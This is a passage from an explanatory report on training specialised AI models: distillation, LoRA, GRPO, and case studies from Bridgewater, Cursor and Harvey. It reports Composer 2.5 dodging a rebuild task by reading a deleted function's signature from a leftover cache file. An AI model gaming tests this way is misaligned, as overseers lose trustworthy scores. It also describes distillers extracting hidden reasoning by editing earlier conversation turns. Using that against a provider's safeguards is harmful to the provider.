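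*DIAL-OPD* (2026) gives the objective in full. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* written by the student, training minimises the average of

Σ_*t* D( *S*(· | *x*, *y*_<*t*) ‖ *T*(· | *x*, *y*_<*t*) ),

where *S* and *T* are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, *y*_<*t* is the answer so far, and

D(*S* ‖ *T*) = Σ_*v* *S*(*v*) log( *S*(*v*) / *T*(*v*) ),

summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The quantity D is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

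This measure penalises a student heavily for writing things the teacher would not, but lightly for using only some of the teacher's options. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to open a letter in two ways. A student that always uses the first has a divergence of 0.69. If the teacher instead uses the first 99% of the time and the student uses each half the time, the divergence is 1.61. *Muted Distillation* (2026), which applies the method to agents, calls this behaviour mode-seeking. It suits an insurer, which needs one reliable way to write a letter more than it needs variety.

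Calculating D over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) describes two versions that use less. The first compares the two models on only the student's most likely tokens (the top 16 in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, 2026). The second scores only the token the student wrote, as log *T* − log *S*. If the student gave that token a 50% chance and the teacher gave it 5%, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 40% and the teacher 80%, the score is +0.69.

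The student therefore gets feedback at every token, including after its own mistakes. If it misreads the date of a leak, the teacher may give a high probability to rechecking the date, and the student can learn to recover. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason the method reduces compounding errors. The feedback is also more specific than the single end-of-answer score that reinforcement learning often provides.

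On-policy distillation can fail because the teacher scores text written by the student, which may be unlike anything the teacher would write. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore argues for testing whether the teacher's scores are reliable on the student's answers. The method can also fail if the student never gets near a good answer, because the teacher then has little worth reinforcing. In that case, an organisation should probably begin with ordinary distillation.

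Standard on-policy distillation assumes that the teacher and student divide text into the same tokens, but models from different families often don't. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) tries to get round this. The organisation also needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, and the surest way to get them is to run an open-weight teacher. Bridgewater used on-policy distillation in its work on financial documents, which the next section covers.

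### What providers allow

The strongest teacher models are proprietary, and their owners restrict how customers may use the outputs. Willison (2026) quotes a June statement from Anthropic that using Claude to develop competing models violates its terms of service. Anthropic added that it would enforce the rule by making Claude Fable 5 less effective without notifying the user, and that it expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

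An organisation should get written permission before it builds a training set from a proprietary model's answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs "to help train, reproduce, or improve another model". This definition depends on permission, so it could cover an insurer that trains an internal claims model on Claude's answers, even though it is debatable whether that model competes with Claude.

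The limits on distillation rest mainly on contracts and technical controls. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, explains that distillation may not infringe copyright because an AI model's outputs may not be subject to it. A company that breaks the provider's terms could still lose its account or face a claim for breach of contract.

The controls became much tighter in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic was already encrypting Claude's reasoning, but distillers could get the model to reveal it by editing earlier parts of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, customers of Fable 5.2 can no longer edit those parts while keeping the reasoning that followed. This also affects ordinary customers, because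 a harness that summarises old steps or swaps tools halfway through a task may now get an error. Anthropic offers its own summarising tool as a replacement.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that such measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes a similar combination of safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

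These figures measure how much reasoning gets out, not how much a student can learn from the text that is still visible. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, visible answers and summaries may be enough for a developer that can also afford reinforcement learning. Altering the visible text isn't a complete solution either. Allouah and colleagues tested a defence that made the teacher's traces less useful for training, which cut the student's GSM8K score from 57% to 34%. But the score recovered to 52% when the student's training gave more weight to the better traces. The defence also nearly tripled the time the teacher took to generate them.

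US lawmakers have concentrated on foreign developers. A House committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging it to in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A separate bill would have the government write guidance for companies on distillation attacks, as Johnson (2026) reported in October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

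### Using an open-weight teacher

Some providers have offered authorised ways to distil their models. CNAS mentions OpenAI's distillation tools for business customers, but OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning service to new users. For most organisations starting now, an open-weight teacher is the simpler choice. They can see its full reasoning and get the probabilities that on-policy distillation needs, and nobody can withdraw it halfway through a project. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used distillation in developing its open model Olmo 3.

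The licence still needs checking, because a November report on Chinese models found that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The accusations against Moonshot also matter here because it develops Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model. A company with government customers may therefore prefer Amazon's Ergo, despite its lower general score.

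An open-weight teacher is also weaker. A student that learned to match Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be almost 27 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Amazon's private business tasks. Carefully filtering the training data to keep only Kimi's successes might take the student somewhat further. To go well beyond Kimi, it would need examples from people who do the job better, or practice on the job itself.

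## Training on expert judgement

Distillation can only teach a model what its teacher has learned. No public text records how one insurer's senior adjusters settle doubtful claims, so even the best frontier model can't reliably predict their decisions. The insurer can instead train a model on the adjusters' past decisions.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes a choice that experts find hard to explain. Investors at the hedge fund Bridgewater have to decide which news to read. An article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland was irrelevant to them, while one about his threat of new tariffs on China was highly relevant. Both articles touch on geopolitics and finance, so an instruction to look for those subjects would not separate them.

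People who label data also develop conventions that aren't clear from the label names. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tried to replace specialised classifiers from 24 research papers with Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each possible answer. In one hate speech dataset, the annotators had used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups and the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev followed the label's literal meaning and applied it to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. Jev scored below the original classifier on 34 of 46 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan attributed 18 of these shortfalls to unstated conventions.

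Writing the conventions down helps only a little. When Šuppa and Kopčan added sentences to Jev's questions that stated the conventions, scores rose by an average of 2.5 points. A full search for better questions, which used 500 labelled examples, raised scores by 14.4 points.

Labelled decisions can convey a standard that nobody has put into words. Suppose insurance adjusters usually pay for slow leaks behind a wall but not under a sink. A model trained on hundreds of these decisions may learn to take into account whether the customer could have seen the water. It may also learn an accidental pattern, such as a phrase that one adjuster often uses in refusals.

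### Low-rank adaptation

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, which takes far more memory than running the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. Most of a model's parameters belong to matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. LoRA replaces each matrix *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*α* / *r*) *BA*,

where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix with *r* columns, *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows, and *α* is a constant. The number *r* is called the rank. *B* starts out filled with zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes it.

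If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million parameters. At rank 16, *A* and *B* together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reports training 10,000 times fewer parameters and using a third of the memory.

*LoRA Without Regret*, by Thinking Machines, which sells a training service called Tinker, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. LoRA did equally well on small and medium-sized datasets if it covered all the model's layers and used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) about ten times that of full fine-tuning. It learned less efficiently when the dataset was too large for the added parameters to absorb, but an insurer is unlikely to have that much data. With LoRA, an insurer could also keep one base model in memory with separate sets of added parameters for water damage, theft and motor claims.

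Reinforcement learning needs even fewer extra parameters, because each attempt provides only about one bit of information, which is whether it succeeded. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplied about 320,000 bits. LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, which gave the model about three million parameters to store those bits in.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

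The simplest way to use labelled decisions is to train the model to predict the expert's label. Another is to let the model reason first and reward it if its final answer matches the label, so the experts don't have to write out any reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method for this kind of reinforcement learning.

1. Give the model a case and generate a group of answers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
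2. Give each answer a reward, such as 1 if it matches the expert's label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Calculate each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group.
4. Make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Limit the size of the change, so that the model doesn't drift too far from its starting point.

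The advantage of answer *i*, with reward *r*_*i*, is

*A*_*i* = (*r*_*i* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose a model decides a claim eight times and agrees with the adjuster twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two matching answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight answers match, or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the claim.

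An older method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If only one of eight attempts matches the label, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. If four match, each gets +1. This helps a model learn from a rare success, but if the label is wrong, the one answer that agrees with it gets the same large boost, so accurate labels are important.

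### The Bridgewater study

In June 2026, five Bridgewater researchers reported on an attempt, made with Thinking Machines, to automate part of their investors' reading. They chose six tasks. Three involve judging relevance: whether an article matters to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading, and whether a research document helps answer an investor's question. Two involve finding where the boilerplate begins in a document or an email. In the sixth, the model decides whether a research document contains any analysis specific to that issue, and finds the last page of that analysis.

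The researchers measured how often a model agreed with Bridgewater's investors, who wanted at least 80% agreement before trusting it in daily work. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% with prompts that only stated the task. Experts then wrote fuller instructions and changed the task of classifying articles to allow three answers: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. A small company's stock market listing, for example, is financial news but matters little to an investor who follows whole economies. These changes raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and automatic prompt optimisation did not raise it further. The best result was 78.2%, from GPT-5.5, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI*.

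Bridgewater first bought training labels from non-expert contractors, and models trained on those labels did badly. When the researchers read a model's reasoning, they realised many labels were wrong. Having experts check everything would have been expensive, so they trained a model on the contractors' labels and tested it on the same documents. Experts reviewed only the cases where the model and the label disagreed.

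This works because a model usually learns the general pattern in its data before it memorises the exceptions. If it can't reproduce a label it was trained on, the case is probably either difficult or mislabelled. But if the contractors all make the same mistake, the model will learn to reproduce it, and no expert will see the case.

The researchers then used Tinker to train the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. Ordinary GRPO improved it greatly but not enough to reach 80%, so they made three changes. They trained on one task at a time in rotation instead of mixing the tasks in each batch. They adopted CISPO, a training objective that caps the influence of any one token. They also added on-policy distillation, with an earlier version of the same model as the teacher. Every 20 steps, the current model became the new teacher if it had beaten the previous best validation score.

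The table shows average accuracy on all six tasks and average F1 on the three relevance tasks. F1 combines precision, the share of documents marked relevant that really are, with recall, the share of relevant documents that the model finds.

| Version of Qwen3-235B | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8 | 55.2 |
| GRPO | 73.5 | 89.0 |
| Final recipe | 84.7 | 93.0 |
| Final recipe without task rotation | 72.2 | 89.0 |
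| Final recipe without CISPO | 74.6 | 90.6 |
| Final recipe without on-policy distillation | 72.4 | 87.9 |
| Final recipe with a fixed teacher | 81.6 | 89.4 |

The final model made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model and recovered 119% of the gap. It also cost 13.8 times less to run per task.

The ablations, in which the researchers removed one change at a time, are harder to interpret. Removing any of the three main changes lowered the score by 10 to 12.5 points, yet all three together had raised ordinary GRPO's score by only 11.2 points. Each change may work only in combination with the others, or results may vary a lot between training runs. The researchers did not publish the test set's size or any repeated runs, which would help to settle this.

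The final recipe also raised accuracy on all six tasks much more than it raised F1 on the relevance tasks, so much of the late improvement probably came from finding boilerplate, which depends more on house conventions than on an investor's taste.

### Comparing a tuned model with an untuned one

Qwen was trained on the investors' decisions, while GPT-5.5 had only written instructions. The study shows that a model trained on expert labels can beat a stronger model given expert prompts. It doesn't show that Qwen would still win if GPT-5.5 had the same training, so it can't rule out a capacity ceiling. The comparison is still realistic for buyers, because companies often can't fine-tune the best proprietary models.

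A frontier model could also have used the labels without any change to its parameters. Šuppa and Kopčan compared several ways of using the same 500 training labels and a validation set. For each method, they measured how much of the gap it closed between Jev with a plain prompt and each paper's own classifier. LoRA training of Qwen3.8-27B closed a median of 97%, while optimising the questions put to Jev and interpreting its answers with a simple statistical model closed 72%. On eight of the 13 tasks, the prompt optimiser GEPA closed only 35% in its standard form. The choice of optimiser matters, and Bridgewater did not say which ones had failed to help.

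The researchers chose the tasks, though Bridgewater says many of its other internal tasks show the same pattern. Thinking Machines sells a training service, and The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that both companies have an interest in the result and that nobody else has checked the numbers. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Bridgewater's own version of the report, credits the investors' labels and "not merely public financial text", but the researchers don't report a comparison with a model trained on public financial text.

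GPT-5.5 is also no longer a frontier model. The researchers would answer that general progress barely helps with these tasks, since GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only marginally more accurate. One would expect this if the models lack private knowledge rather than reasoning ability. But two neighbouring versions of one company's model are weak evidence about later ones.

Newer models made a big difference in a similar project at the online tutoring company Preply. Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (2026), in *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, trained small models to find 34 grammatical concepts in what language learners say. For an answer to count as correct, the model had to name the concept, quote the exact words and judge whether the learner had used the concept properly. The table shows results on 689 typical utterances that human annotators had labelled.

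| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 67.8 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, trained on raw labels | 56.6 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, trained on improved labels | 82.7 | 85.2 |

Without any training on the task, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 59% of the gap in recall between GPT-5.4 and the best small model. The small model's recall was still nine points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and it cost about one-sixteenth as much to serve as GPT-5.4. An organisation in this position should rerun the comparison whenever a new frontier model appears.

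The Preply results are also strong evidence for cleaning labels. Celikik and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label the data and then review its labels with hints from grammar software. They also used a program to reject invalid labels and added artificial examples of rare concepts and errors. Together these steps nearly doubled recall, and the student model, with 0.8 billion parameters, outperformed its teacher.

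Fine-tuning is less useful when public text already covers the task well. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) compared models that sorted Reddit posts by mental health condition. An untuned frontier model had the highest F1 for anxiety, 0.846, while a much smaller model trained on 29,558 posts reached 0.831. Each label was just the forum the post came from, and a frontier model's pretraining data will have included many similar posts.

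### Very small models for extracting facts

Christou and Tsoumakas (*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, 2026) tested how small a tuned model can be. In their version of relation extraction, a model reads a sentence with two marked names and chooses the relation between them from a fixed list of relations, such as the one between a person and the school they attended. They trained five models with 360 million to three billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card, using a memory-saving form of LoRA.

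The table shows average F1 on seven benchmarks drawn from news, Wikipedia and other web text. Some prompts included two worked examples. RoBERTa is an older kind of model that can only assign labels from a fixed set, and Christou and Tsoumakas trained a separate copy for each benchmark.

| Model | Parameters | Examples in prompt | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 3 billion | 2 | 0.844 |
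| Qwen2.5-0.5B, tuned | 0.5 billion | 2 | 0.828 |
| RoBERTa-base, tuned | 0.125 billion | 0 | 0.826 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 3 billion | 0 | 0.821 |
| SmolLM2-360M, tuned | 0.36 billion | 2 | 0.735 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, tuned | 0.5 billion | 0 | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.4, untuned | Not published | 0 | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, untuned | Not published | 0 | 0.662 |
| SmolLM2-360M, tuned | 0.36 billion | 0 | 0.527 |

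Qwen2.5-0.5B beat both untuned commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude, on all seven benchmarks, but it had two examples in its prompt and they had none. Without examples, Qwen's average lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 13.5 points to two, and SmolLM2-360M fell well behind both commercial models. The three-billion-parameter Llama kept a clear lead with or without examples, so the evidence for it is much stronger than for the models below a billion parameters.

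RoBERTa's success suggests that labelled data matters more here than the type of model. Some of the tasks may also need very little understanding. In one benchmark, the types of the two names determine the relation, so a lookup table would score 100%.

The tuned models had larger leads on biographies and novels, but those leads partly reflect how the benchmarks were made. The best three-billion-parameter model led GPT-5.4 by about nine points on biographies, which people had labelled, and by 43 on novels, which GPT-4o had labelled. A trained model could therefore learn GPT-4o's labelling habits on the novels. GPT-5.4 also gave an answer outside the permitted list in 13% of cases across the two benchmarks, an error that software could largely prevent.

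Christou and Tsoumakas used default reasoning settings for the commercial models and trained each small model only once. They attribute the results to adaptation to the task and don't claim that small models are inherently better.

### How many labels a project needs

The number of examples varies enormously between projects.

| Project | Training examples | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Šuppa and Kopčan | 500, plus 376 to 1,000 for validation | Published research datasets |
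| Huynh and Pham, model tuned with LoRA | 9,997 | The forum each post came from |
| Celikik and colleagues | About 187,000 | GPT-5.4 with automatic checks |
| Christou and Tsoumakas | Up to 200,000 | Research datasets, one labelled by GPT-4o |
| Bridgewater | Not published | Contractors, with experts on disputed cases |

The largest projects drew on existing datasets or had a model do much of the labelling, so the smallest are a better guide for an organisation that depends on its own experts. At three minutes per claim, an adjuster would need 44 to 75 hours to label 500 training examples and the validation set. Before labelling begins, the organisation should also check whether a prompt is enough. Without any labels, Jev matched or beat the original classifier on 12 of the 46 test sets, including five of the six with only two possible answers but none of the five with more than 300.

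### How narrow the resulting skill is

A model trained this way learns one kind of decision about one kind of material, and its advantage can shrink quickly on anything else. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), a tuned model led frontier models by 15 to 20 points on the main benchmark but by only 7.4 on real documents outside it. Most of the benefit of fine-tuning came from sticking to a fixed list of 51 subcategories, not from understanding the documents better.

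The model may also rely on a shortcut that happens to work in the training data. About 69% of the anxiety posts in Huynh and Pham's data contained the word "anxiety" or a variant of it. When the researchers removed condition names from the posts, the score of a three-billion-parameter model tuned with LoRA fell by 25.4 points, compared with 8.6 for an untuned frontier model. A screening tool with this weakness would miss people who have not yet named their condition, and they may need screening most.

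Even a tuned model can answer in the wrong format. One of Christou and Tsoumakas's three-billion-parameter models scored only 0.28 when its prompt contained no examples, because it answered with labels from the wrong dataset.

Bridgewater's later paper, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), describes a method that guarantees a minimum accuracy on new cases after such training, with a 5% chance that the guarantee is wrong. For Qwen3.5-4B, the guaranteed minimum was 9% to 51% above the untrained model's accuracy in four fields, including mathematics and programming. But the guarantee covers only new cases of the same kind as the training data, and the researchers used over 400,000 training prompts in each field.

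An insurer's claims change as it rewrites its policies and sells to new customers. It should therefore test a tuned model on its most recent claims. A random sample from the same years as the training data would make the model look more reliable than it is.

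## Reinforcement learning in realistic working environments

Bridgewater trained its model to make single judgements about documents, but most professional tasks involve a series of steps. An insurance adjuster, for example, opens a file, looks up the policy, works out a payment and writes a letter, and an early mistake may only become visible at the end. Some developers now train models on whole tasks like this, in a copy of the software the models will use at work.

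### Training on a whole job

An environment is a sealed-off workspace where a model can practise without affecting anything real. For a water damage claim, it would contain the 60 documents in the file, the policy lookup, the payment calculator and an instruction such as "settle this claim".

1. Give the model the instruction and let it work. After each action, such as opening a document, the software returns the result and the model chooses its next action.
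2. Have the model do the same job several more times, always from the same starting point.
3. Score the finished work from each attempt with a program, a rubric or both. This score is the reward.
4. Compare the attempts with each other, as in GRPO, and adjust the parameters so that the actions in the better attempts become more likely.
5. Repeat with other jobs, using the updated model.

The main difficulty is that one score has to cover hundreds of actions. If an attempt succeeds, training makes all of its actions more likely, including the pointless ones. Useful actions become more likely overall because they appear more often in good attempts than in bad ones, but this difference takes a great many attempts to emerge. Each attempt also needs its own running copy of the workspace.

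### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor makes a program in which software developers work alongside AI agents. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model trained only for programming. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training in unusual detail.

The team started by comparing three open-weight models. Kimi K2.5 answered 83.2% of a set of programming questions correctly, ahead of GLM-5 (79.2%) and DeepSeek V3.2 (68.9%). DeepSeek was better at predicting Cursor's own code and at keeping track of edits to a file, but Kimi was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The team wanted a base model with good knowledge and ignored the models' scores as agents, because reinforcement learning can change those drastically.

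Cursor then did continued pretraining, which is more next-token prediction on text from one field, in this case mostly code. To test whether this stage helped, the team gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The better a version had become at predicting Cursor's code, the higher the reward it later reached. Three versions of one model are weak evidence, but the result makes sense, because reinforcement learning can only reward the right use of a programming library if the model knows enough to try it.

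The reinforcement learning took place in the harness that customers use, with the same tools for editing files, running commands and searching. Cursor even ran a duplicate of its own servers so that the tools would behave as they do in the product. It changed the standard training method in one respect that matters for anyone who scores work on style as well as correctness. GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, while Cursor used only

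*A*_*i* = *r*_*i* − mean(*r*).

If all eight attempts at a task are correct but one loses 0.01 for an untidy comment, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had failed completely while the other seven succeeded. Cursor's version gives it about −0.009.

Long tasks can overflow the model's context, so Composer 2 periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. An ordinary harness prompts the model for a summary, but the model isn't trained to write a good one. Cursor applied the final reward to the summaries as well as the actions, so training discouraged summaries that lost crucial information. Cursor found that this led to fewer errors than prompted summaries and used far fewer tokens.

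Cursor also subtracted a penalty for effort. If *x* is a weighted total of an attempt's tokens, tool calls and turns, the penalty is

*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *ax*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) / (*a*(1 − *q*)),

where *a* and *q* control the shape of the curve. With *a* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the first three units of effort cost two points, and so do the nine units between 15 and 24. The model therefore has a strong reason to be quick on an easy request and little reason to cut short a hard one.

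Rewards can have side effects. During training, the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another point it stopped using any tool except the command line. The team watched for such habits and added rewards to correct them.

### How much of the gap Composer 2 closed

The table shows percentage scores in Cursor's harness. CursorBench is the company's private test, built from its engineers' sessions. SWE-bench Multilingual covers software repairs in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench covers command-line work.

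| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 91% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 | 74% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 75% |

These are among the best results for any adapted model, but they depend heavily on which score is used for the base model. Kimi K2.5's developer, Moonshot, reported a score of 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual in a different set-up. Compared with that score, Composer 2 gained only 0.7 points and recovered 18% of the gap. On Terminal-Bench, it recovered 45%, based on the scores that Moonshot and OpenAI reported for their own models.

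Much of the improvement on SWE-bench Multilingual may therefore have come from learning to work in Cursor's harness. That would still help Cursor's customers, who use the model only in that harness, but it would make the improvement weaker evidence that Composer 2 got better at programming.

The same problem probably affects the 91% on CursorBench, though nobody outside the company can check. Cursor had good reasons to write its own benchmark. Its tasks are much closer to daily work, with shorter, vaguer instructions and a median of 181 changed lines, compared with seven to ten in two public tests. But Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the company used the test throughout development, and repeatedly choosing whatever raises a score tends to fit a model to that test.

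An insurer that builds its own claims test will face the same temptation. It should keep a second set of claims that nobody looks at until the end, and run the base model in the harness that suits that model best. Otherwise it may credit training with an improvement that a few changes to the tools could have produced.

### Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5

Composer 2.5 uses the same Kimi K2.5 base with much more training. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, Cursor put 85% of the computation into its additional training. If the total includes Moonshot's original training, Cursor used more than five times as much computation as Moonshot did. Few organisations could adapt a model on this scale.

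Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two changes to the method. The first deals with mistakes that barely affect the final score, such as one call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid ones. The training software goes back to that moment and inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools. The hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action, and training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it. This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with the hint.

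The second change was to use 25 times as many artificial tasks. For some of them, an agent deleted a feature from a working program and the model had to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests checked the result. Composer 2.5 found ways to avoid the work, in one case by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. A claims model might learn to find the adjuster's decision in a document's hidden data, so an insurer would need to read a sample of successful attempts as well as count them.

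The table gives scores and average costs per task from two versions of Cursor's benchmark in July 2026. Cursor added tasks on instruction following and advanced tool use in version 3.2.

| Model | Version 3.1 (%) | Cost | Version 3.2 (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 Max | 72.9 | $18.02 | 70.5 | $17.32 |
| Grok 4.5 High | – | – | 66.7 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 Extra High | 64.3 | $4.37 | 58.4 | $2.85 |
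| Composer 2.5 | 63.2 | $0.55 | 56.1 | $0.44 |
| Kimi K3 Max | – | – | 60.8 | $2.70 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2 | $0.56 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9 | $0.87 | – | – |

On version 3.1, Composer 2.5 closed 97% of the gap between its base model and GPT-5.5, and 76% of the gap to Fable 5, at about 3% of Fable's cost. Part of the saving comes from Cursor's pricing. Composer 2.5 used 60% more tokens per task than Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture, but still cost 37% less.

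Composer 2.5 lost 7.1 points when Cursor added the new kinds of task, more than any other model that appears in both tables. This specialised model seems to have been better at the kinds of work it had practised than at programming in general. It also fell behind Kimi K3, a newer general model that Cursor had not trained, although K3 cost six times as much per task.

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then acquired Cursor, and in July 2026 the two released Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes as a tool for coding and agentic work. The companies trained this larger model together on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data. They added research papers, science problems and office work, so Grok 4.5 is a general model with a strength in programming. Its reinforcement learning used problems that even frontier models failed to solve, in environments that groups of AI agents helped build.

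Grok 4.5's score on CursorBench is unreliable. Cursor admits in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that it accidentally included an earlier copy of its own codebase in the training data, and that it doesn't know how much this raised the score. CursorBench had been attractive because its tasks came from private code that no model should have seen. Any organisation that draws both its training data and its tests from its own records can make the same mistake.

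Composer 2.5 appears to be the last of its line so far. Cursor promised in July to release more models of that size, but by November the models menu in Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* listed only Grok. The newest version, Grok 4.7, has a larger base model but scored only 46.3% on a harder version of CursorBench, compared with 60.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026). Cursor had gained access to far more computing power, which alone could explain why it moved to larger models. The move therefore doesn't establish that a specialised mid-tier model had reached its limit, even at a company with some of the best programming data.

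### Training on legal work

Legal work has no equivalent of software tests, so developers have to base the reward on rubrics. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which the Stanford students used to test their legal harness, covers 24 practice areas. Each task gives the model a client's documents and a short request like one a partner might send. A language model then grades the finished memo or contract against each item in the rubric.

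The training company Fireworks AI ran an early experiment with 100 of these tasks. It had Kimi K2.6 attempt tasks from the benchmark, then fine-tuned the model on the work that met the rubrics. Separately, it used reinforcement learning with a reward for each rubric item.

| Model | Mean rubric score (%) | Tasks with every item met | Cost of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.1 | 14 | $954 |
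| GPT-5.5 | 89.2 | 11 | $560 |
| GLM 5.1 | 89.2 | 12 | $121 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.3 | 11 | $75 |
| Kimi K2.6, fine-tuned | 87.6 | 15 | $84 |
| Kimi K2.6, reinforcement learning | 88.6 | not reported | not reported |

Fine-tuning recovered 27% of the gap to Opus 4.7 in mean rubric score and 133% of the gap in all-pass rate. The second figure reflects a gain of four tasks in 100 against an original gap of three, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

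Reinforcement learning raised the mean score more, but most of its lead over the base model came from a jump between the 43rd and 44th of 46 training steps. Fireworks also checked the score on the same 100 tasks throughout, so another run might well have ended lower. GLM 5.1, with no legal training, had a higher mean score than either trained version of Kimi and matched GPT-5.5 for about a fifth of the price. Choosing a different open-weight model was at least as effective as this first attempt at training. Fireworks also tried letting GLM consult Opus, which requires no training.

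### Harvey Tenet

Harvey followed this with a much larger project, Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 that it trained with Fireworks and introduced in August 2026. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes about 1,750 training tasks and two months of work on roughly 150 Nvidia B300 chips. Harvey used no customer data. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that the company hired lawyers to invent disputes and case files and to grade how models handled them.

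The reward had three parts: the share of rubric items met, a score for the number of underlying legal issues solved, and a bonus for meeting every item. The bonus matters because, on a task with 50 items, meeting the last one raises the share by only 0.02 but turns a flawed draft into an acceptable one.

Harvey used LoRA and a relative of GRPO called group-sequence policy optimisation, which bases its updates on the probability of a whole answer instead of individual tokens. Unlike Cursor, Harvey kept the step that magnifies small score differences within a group of attempts. It dealt with the resulting noise by marking the attempts again whenever their scores were nearly equal.

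The table compares Tenet with Kimi K3, using figures from Fireworks AI. The first two rows show all-pass rates. The last two tests come from other companies, and Harvey did not train on either.

| Test | Kimi K3 (%) | Tenet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 10.8 | 19.7 |
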